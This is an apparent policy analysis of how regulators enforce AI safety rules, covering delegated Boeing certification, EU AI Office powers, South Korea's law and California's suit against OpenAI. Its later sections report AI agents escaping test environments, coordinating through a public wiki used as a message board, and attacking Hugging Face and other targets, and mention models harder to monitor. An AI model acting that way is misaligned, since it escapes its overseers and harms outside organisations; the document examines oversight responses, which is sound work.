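The workload seems manageable. If twelve developers each submitted ten evaluations a year, repeating one in five would mean 24 repeat tests, about one every two weeks. A developer that falsified one evaluation would have a 20 percent chance of being caught. If it falsified three, the chance would be 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), and if it falsified all ten, 89 percent. The evaluators would need the same version of the model that the developer tested. Developers often replace their models, so the regulator would have to require them to keep a copy of that version.

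### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used manufacturers' employees as its experts. It had delegated some certification work to manufacturers for over 50 years, and in 2005 it created a programme that delegated more. Selected employees of a manufacturer checked for the FAA whether a design met the rules. They were meant to handle well-understood, low-risk designs, while the FAA's own engineers concentrated on anything new or critical to safety.

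In 2013, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after two of the aircraft crashed.

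In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it false readings. Boeing had not classified the software as critical to safety. In 2013 the company decided not to emphasise it as a new function because that could bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In 2012, when the software activated in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, where federal guidelines assume four seconds or less, and found the situation "catastrophic". Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

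In 2016 one of Boeing's experts asked colleagues what would happen if the software activated repeatedly or received bad sensor data, as happened in the crashes. Boeing didn't deal with the concern properly, and the employee didn't report it to the FAA. The rules did not always require these employees to tell the FAA what they knew. In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of those who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

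The FAA was poorly placed to notice what it wasn't told. Its office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, and that the system did not make the Boeing staff who did delegated work for the FAA independent enough. Having its own experts also didn't guarantee that the FAA would follow their advice. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, including on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

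Delegation had long appeared to work. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger fatality while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Delegation probably did work well for familiar parts, with which the FAA and the manufacturers had decades of experience, but it failed on new software whose importance the manufacturer had a reason to play down. Advanced AI has few familiar parts, and developers produce most of the evidence about their own models.

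Regulators could take an easy precaution based on the 2016 episode by requiring developers to send them any written objection from an evaluator to a safety conclusion, along with the reply. An official who read that a developer's own biologist thought a test was too easy would know which test to examine, even without being a biologist. Managers might respond by discouraging people from writing objections down, so the rule would also need to let evaluators send objections to the regulator confidentially, without going through their managers.

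### What expertise AI regulators have now

In May 2024, the European Commission planned for its AI Office to have about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. They work on the whole AI Act and on promoting AI in Europe, so only some of them supervise advanced models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The 2026 amendments were also set to make the office responsible for AI products that developers build on their own models and for AI within very large online platforms.

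The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model without first showing that its information requests have failed, and it can appoint panel members to do the work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. The office's structure also includes a lead scientific adviser to maintain the scientific quality of its evaluations. Officials can therefore consult an expert when they don't understand an answer, but these arrangements don't provide a team that can spend three months testing a model. Advisers can also help only if staff recognise when to ask them.

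In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, told European leaders that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

A regulator could rely on embedded evaluation, in which outside experts work inside a developer for an extended period, with access like an employee's to its models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Evaluators could examine models the company uses only internally, its monitoring systems and its incident records, none of which an outsider could test through a public product. A problem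 like the one with MCAS would be much harder to hide from them.

The Commission is still asking which qualifications evaluators need, how to count experience that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing, how long they should stay, and when a developer may delay or black out their findings. It suggests rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before changing employers, but Gujarat had rotation rules for years without getting honest reports. The Commission's questions, which are only illustrative, don't cover who should choose and pay the evaluators.

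California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). These hires suit the state's law, SB 53, because proving that a company broke its own framework mostly requires people who can find and interpret its records. Even a few could make a real difference. The state would need many more experts to judge the frameworks themselves, and the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill before passing it.

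### Where to borrow expertise

The fastest way for a regulator to acquire skill is secondment, in which a university or developer lends it a specialist for a year or two. Specialists from developers know the current methods best, but they may be judging former colleagues and hoping to return to them. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict when they acted for the FAA. Academics have fewer conflicts but may never have tested a model at full scale. Either could design a questionnaire or train permanent staff, but for a decision about a particular company, the regulator should use someone who doesn't have a job waiting there. It also needs permanent staff who can tell when a seconded expert is wrong, or it will become dependent on those experts.

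Government AI institutes have more people and better equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models but can't fine anyone and depends largely on developers' cooperation. If it began sending its results to prosecutors, developers might stop giving it early access. It could avoid that by sharing its methods and leaving regulators to run the tests under their own legal powers. Some of this sharing has begun. Christoph describes an international network that is developing common approaches to evaluation and whose members include the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea.

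Paid outside evaluators could add more capacity than either, provided the developer doesn't control their income. A regulator could charge every developer a fee, pay evaluators from the pooled money and assign them itself. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations can do the work and some of them also advise the companies. Even with few evaluators, a regulator could at least stop developers from dismissing one after a bad report, and could repeat a sample of the tests.

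Whistleblowers are a regulator's cheapest and best-informed source. A safety researcher can tell an official which test the company skipped, who objected and where the memo is, so the official can request the memo instead of needing an expert to investigate. The survey that revealed the pressure on Boeing's staff reached the congressional committee through a whistleblower.

A regulator can't count on whistleblowers coming forward, though. Boeing's worried employee raised the problem only internally, and the committee heard about it after 346 people had died. The legal protection also has gaps. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports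 of lawbreaking but may not cover a danger that breaks no rule. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding or a grudge, and they need to answer quickly, since an employee who hears nothing for six months is unlikely to write again.

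## How has the European Union's dialogue-first approach worked so far?

The EU's AI Office spent a year talking to developers before it could penalise any of them. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026, and in the first four months it publicly used only one, the power to demand information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the European Commission may open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January.

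### What the office can do, step by step

The office's preferred "technical compliance dialogues" are informal. Under the AI Act, the office can also open a formal "structured dialogue" before using any of the first three powers in this table.

| Power | What it allows | Public use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Yes, since 24 August |
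| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it | None announced |
| Order (Article 93) | Require compliance or safety measures, or take the model off the market | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Refusing to answer is itself punishable, as Stan notes, and so is giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. These penalties make even the mildest power somewhat useful against cosmetic compliance. A developer that describes a test it never ran commits a new violation, which officials can prove from records without judging the test.

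If the answers are inadequate, the office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model), the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Officials can also make the developer stop logging what they do, since it could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to pass. The Commission chooses the outside experts and has to consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months, whereas the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

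Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can order a developer to meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as documentation. But it can order safety measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". As worded, the article doesn't let the Commission order a developer to run a bioweapons test it skipped until an evaluation has raised that concern. The Commission could instead go straight to a fine, or restrict the model's sale, for which the article sets no such condition.

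A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. Christoph explains that if the Commission makes these commitments binding, it can end the matter without finding a violation, much as it does in competition cases. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks them. Commitments may be the office's best tool for building compliance capacity because, unlike fines, they can specify staff, tests and dates.

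Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose the fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so a developer can't avoid a fine by replacing the model.

The Commission doesn't have to follow these steps in order when the danger is urgent. If there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a violation, it can take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. In principle, the office could stop a dangerous release without first spending months on advice.

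### A year of talks

According to the European Commission, the AI Office used the dialogues in the year before its powers began to clarify what the law required and to improve how developers assessed and reduced risks. It depended on developers' goodwill for access to documents and models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, pointed out in June 2026 that information requests and access to models would become mandatory only in August.

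Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, calls that year's supervision "very cooperative". The goodwill gave the EU some access to models. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before anyone could compel it to. By September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

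The talks were much less successful at getting companies to do their paperwork.

### The first formal requests

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Some reports say 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Virkkunen on requests already sent that week.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The Commission also sent safety questions to an undisclosed number of developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' advice, and how they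 monitored a model's use after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The office sent formal letters to more than 30 companies, and for many of them this seems to have been the second step of an escalation rather than part of a sweep. It appears to have chosen these companies because they had not responded to milder approaches. Virkkunen said the office left out some leading developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

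The copyright letters are also the best public evidence of what the soft year achieved, and that evidence is unfavourable. Publishing a summary of training data takes no rare expertise, but after 12 months more than 30 companies still had not published one or had not answered the office's questions, and dialogue can't help companies that don't take part. Some of these companies may have broken no rule, since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and some small companies may not have realised that they were providers.

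Mätzler took the letters as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought understated their importance.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with the office when their agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked outside organisations. For a while the Commission continued the dialogue, but in a sharper tone. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

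OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that both companies and several Chinese ones had received requests. On 9 October, the office's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models and how far people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission.

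In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked more detailed questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is probably the most useful, because it concerns what the company can do now, and officials can ask for dated evidence of each change.

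Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings might be close, but the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If proceedings open by January, the office will have moved from private talks to a formal case about six months after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. That is quick for a new regulator, but a developer can release a new model in the same time.

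The legal basis for the case would be uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether a test is still a laboratory test once the model has reached the internet.

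In Kleiman's model, a regulator that loses its first case also loses its hold over the firms that were watching. The Commission would have a stronger case against a company that answered an information request falsely, because the false answer is itself the violation. A late incident report would also be easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, although the company might again rely on the exemption. OpenAI has filed a report about agents that used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

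### What remains secret

The Commission has not published the full list of companies that received requests, its questions or their answers. It has not said how many dialogues it has held, what it asked for in them, or whether any developer added a test, hired an evaluator or delayed a release as a result. It also declined to say which versions of the two companies' models are available in the EU.

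Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an incident report may describe a weakness that attackers could use. But outsiders cannot check the Commission's claim that dialogue improves safety practices. The office could fix part of this problem with little effort by publishing an anonymous summary of the answers, such as how many developers let outside evaluators test a model before release and what the better answers had in common. Developers with poor answers could also use the summary to see what to copy.

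### Does signing the Code earn favours?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and fewer questions than other companies will face.

From the first day, the office trusted companies that signed the Code, although they had only promised to behave well. This favour becomes part of an escalation strategy if the office withdraws its trust from signatories that perform badly. Its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, suggest that it is willing to do so. Nobody outside the Commission can say whether Meta, which refused to sign, has had to answer more questions than Google, a signatory. That comparison would be the obvious way to test how much signing matters.

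Officials have a practical reason to ask non-signatories for more information. They can compare a signatory's conduct with a list of commitments they already understand, but a company that uses its own method has to explain that method before anyone can judge it. This reason doesn't apply when a non-signatory does the same things as the signatories. If Meta ran the same evaluation as Google and kept the same records, asking Meta for twice as much detail would only punish it for not signing.

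The distinction between signatories and non-signatories should also matter less each year. In 2025 the office had almost nothing to judge companies by except whether they had signed. It now has a first set of answers from both groups and could use the quality of those answers to decide which companies to question next.

### How quickly should the office climb?

The Commission argues that dialogue lets it assess a developer and help it at the same time, because officials learn how the company tests its models and the company learns what the law requires. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" after its enforcement powers began.

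In July, before the enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the office to concentrate its roughly 35 enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Cyberattacks were a possible place to start, but Touzet warned against neglecting biological risks just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

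In an open letter to European leaders in November, Pour Demain and other signatories called for the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the risk changed during 2026, when the latest models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European computers. They also think full enforcement would benefit European companies.

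The Commission and its critics both favor escalating when dialogue fails, but they disagree about how soon to conclude that it has failed. The critics are right that a threat loses force if nobody has seen it carried out, and Scholz's model of cooperation implies the same. But a fine requires a violation that the Commission can prove in court, and the summer's incidents may not provide one. An evaluation requires much less, so the office could test a model from one of the two companies now. It would learn something whatever the courts later decide about the exemption.

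American politics complicates the timing of enforcement. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Because most of the leading AI developers are American, the Commission has a reason to avoid highly public enforcement, and developers have a reason to doubt that it will happen. An early evaluation, which needs no public announcement, might suit the Commission better than an early fine.

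### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has used this sequence before, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and gives the Commission similar powers to request information, accept commitments and impose fines. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act to X, formerly Twitter.

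| Step in the case against X | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First information request | 12 October 2023 | |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | 2 months |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 7 months |
| Fine of €120 million | 5 December 2025 | 17 months |

The whole process took almost 26 months. The fine covered X's paid check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, but not the illegal content that had prompted the first request. X was still selling the check marks under the disputed design when it was fined.

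If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic also took 26 months from the requests of October 2026, the fine would come in December 2028. A developer that releases a model every six months would have released four newer models by then. The AI Office may be slower still because, as Christoph notes, the team behind the platform cases had more staff and already had years of experience in competition law.

Other platforms changed much sooner, and without a fine. LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined, and campaigners said this could reveal sensitive facts such as a person's religion. The Commission sent LinkedIn an information request in March 2024, and the company switched the feature off in the EU 12 weeks later.

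TikTok moved even faster. In April 2024 it was running a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the scheme as an urgent measure. TikTok suspended it within two days, and in August the Commission accepted a binding commitment never to bring it back to the EU. The case took 105 days from opening to commitment.

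The online marketplace AliExpress took 15 months to reach binding commitments on issues including how it detects illegal products. Those commitments required new systems, not just the removal of a feature, so this timeline is a better guide to how long an AI developer might take to build an incident log or a new evaluation.

Christoph writes that platforms "recalibrated" once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. These cases support that claim for companies that could give up a feature without losing much. X is the counterexample, because its wealthy owner opposed the law and was prepared to wait. The speed of TikTok's retreat also suggests that the threat of immediate suspension had more effect than a distant fine. The AI Office can make an equivalent threat through its interim measures, but it will have more trouble checking compliance, because nobody outside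 a laboratory can see whether a test takes place. TikTok's removal of its rewards was visible to anyone with a phone.

### South Korea's longer soft start

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and reduce risks and have a system for responding to incidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the law, said it would impose no fines for at least a year. During that time, it said, it would run a help desk for companies and investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

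Under that promise, fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, so the grace period still applies in December 2026. Developers can't plan around an exact date, because "at least a year" has no fixed end. The EU's year without enforcement had an end date set in the statute, which gave companies a deadline to work towards and left officials no easy way to extend it under pressure.

The Korean grace period probably weakens deterrence only slightly, because the law's fines were too small to deter much anyway. The maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000. In the earlier example of a developer that saves $5 million by skipping an evaluation, a fine of that size would not deter the developer even if it were certain. The law also escalates in steps, since a developer that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem.

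South Korea is therefore a clearer test than the EU of how well advice works without threats, because it offers companies a help desk and has almost no severe penalties. If Korean developers' risk assessments are as good as European ones, that would suggest that most companies needed explanations more than threats. The comparison will be difficult, though, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic operate in both places and will probably prepare one set of tests to satisfy the stricter regulator.

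## What have lawsuits and emergency powers achieved in the United States?

While the AI Office was still talking to developers, American officials used laws that predate modern AI to sue one developer and force another to withdraw two models. No case under SB 53, which California wrote specifically to regulate AI developers, was publicly known by early December 2026, although a watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of breaking it.

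### The accusations under SB 53

The first accusation, reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Midas Project said the company had skipped safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project thought this rating alone required extra protection against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies, and no definitive test, for measuring such independence.

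To win that case, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge about what a sentence meant and then about what the model could do. The second argument would have required technical experts, whom the state is only starting to hire.

The September accusation would be much easier to prove. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promises to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it assigns the model to one of three risk tiers, which determine the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk tiers for any of them. OpenAI had assessed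 the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. An official could find out by asking for up to twelve dated assessments, one for each danger in each release, without judging whether they were correct. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

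The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It may be preparing a case in private. Meanwhile, other developers can't tell whether the state considers a missing tier a violation, and a short public letter would be enough to tell them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could conduct cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, according to a letter that state attorneys general (2026) sent the company. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting attacks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had published no loss-of-control tier for GPT-5.6.

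The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

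OpenAI says it learned of the incident only when Hugging Face told it days later. One of the world's best-funded developers therefore lacked a basic part of compliance capacity, the ability to detect its own incidents.

The attack fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the law didn't require a report. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have imposed duties before a developer began training a model. It would also have required reports of models acting on their own if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It's debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met that test, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider the question.

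### From negotiation to a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). It is also the first clear example of exemplary prosecution over the safety of advanced AI, though the state had already tried milder steps with OpenAI.

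A year earlier, Bonta had finished negotiating with OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) said the state had won concessions ensuring that safety "will be prioritized". The same day, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that let a safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent block the release of a model. The power to block a release was little use in July, because the agents escaped during an internal test.

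In a letter dated 4 August, after the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They promised "decisive action". Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the lawsuit followed 47 days later.

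The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A judge can settle much of this dispute by comparing what the state asked for with what it received. California has no equivalent of the European fine for failing to answer an information request, so an attorney general dissatisfied with a reply normally has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit gives the state a second way to get the documents, because each side can demand evidence from the other.

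OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state put that number in its complaint and press release. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that counting incidents is risky, although the state attacks OpenAI even more strongly in the complaint for withholding the details.

### Why California used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Neither *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions an SB 53 claim. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, including one that another statute forbids. SB 53 punishes large developers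 that don't follow their frameworks, which would fit an allegation, reported by Headwaters Wire, that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

| Law | What the state has to prove | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer broke a specific duty, such as following its framework or reporting an incident on time | Up to $1 million per violation |
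| Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, money back for those who lost it, and a court order |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as safety | An order to remove the danger |

The older laws are useful mainly because they allow court orders, while under SB 53 the state can win only money. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its experiments or improve its test environment. Unlike a fine, such an order would make OpenAI better able to comply.

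The older Unfair Competition Law also makes deception easier to prove than SB 53 does. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were likely to deceive people, but not that its managers meant to mislead anyone or knew the assurances were wrong.

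The size of the penalty will depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation could cost $5,000 in total. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single SB 53 violation. If it counted 100,000 Californian customers who saw a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $500 million. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations of this law and a related one on advertising, and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of pelvic implants. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the challenged practices.

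The nuisance claim could be slower and harder. Californian cities and counties used the same law against companies that had promoted lead paint. They filed the case in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. They had to prove that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. That may explain why Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards, and points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

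Neither of these laws defines a safe test environment. The judge would have to decide what counts as safe, probably after hearing experts for each side disagree. Other developers would learn the standard only if the judgment or settlement described the monitoring OpenAI should have had.

Other states have used similar laws to address a different problem. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states claim that ChatGPT harms children and encourages paranoia, suicide and violence, Boone reports. OpenAI said it had built protections for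 children and would keep improving the model. These suits could change how the company designs and advertises its chatbot, but they concern a product already on sale and offer little guidance on how a developer should test a dangerous model before release. They also give OpenAI's lawyers and safety staff more to respond to at once.

### Is California singling out OpenAI?

In public, OpenAI mainly argues that Bonta's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The company is partly right. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta had said on 30 September that the state was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but he sued only OpenAI.

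A few days before Bonta's suit, four non-profit groups took the opposite approach and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including an attempted hack of a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

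This is close to a sweep by private plaintiffs, but they can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement if it diverted resources to respond to a threat to its mission. The defendants will presumably dispute that these groups did so, and the court may spend months on the plaintiffs' right to sue before it considers the defendants' safety practices.

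Choosing OpenAI is still defensible. Its agents carried out the most serious known attack, and the state says the company obstructed the investigation, which would justify treating it more harshly than a company with the same problem that cooperated. A regulator with few lawyers also can't sue five of the richest companies in the world at once. But the state would do more to deter the others if it explained what separated OpenAI from Anthropic and Meta. Developers will conclude that they need to keep their agents from reaching outsiders if the difference was the harm to another company, and they'll have a reason to cooperate with investigators if it was the poor answers to the subpoena.

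### What developers changed, and when

Most of the visible changes came before the lawsuit:

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the attack; Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days |
| 4 August | State attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests | |
| 21 August | | OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
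| 25 September | | OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models |
| 30 September | Bonta served a subpoena | |
| 1 October | | OpenAI ended the pause |
| 9 October | | Anthropic announced it had suspended internet access in its internal evaluations |
| 16 November | Bonta sued OpenAI | |

OpenAI also says it published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its agents. It listed these measures in its response to the suit, so the suit can't have caused them. The expectation of a lawsuit might have prompted them, because the August letter threatened action. But OpenAI also had to reassure customers, answer the European Commission's questions about the same incidents, and stop its own agents from attacking its internal systems,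 and any of these could have been reason enough to act.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The state had not sued the company, so discovering such incidents may be enough to make a developer act. But Anthropic also knew that Bonta was watching it, so we can't tell what it would have done without any threat.

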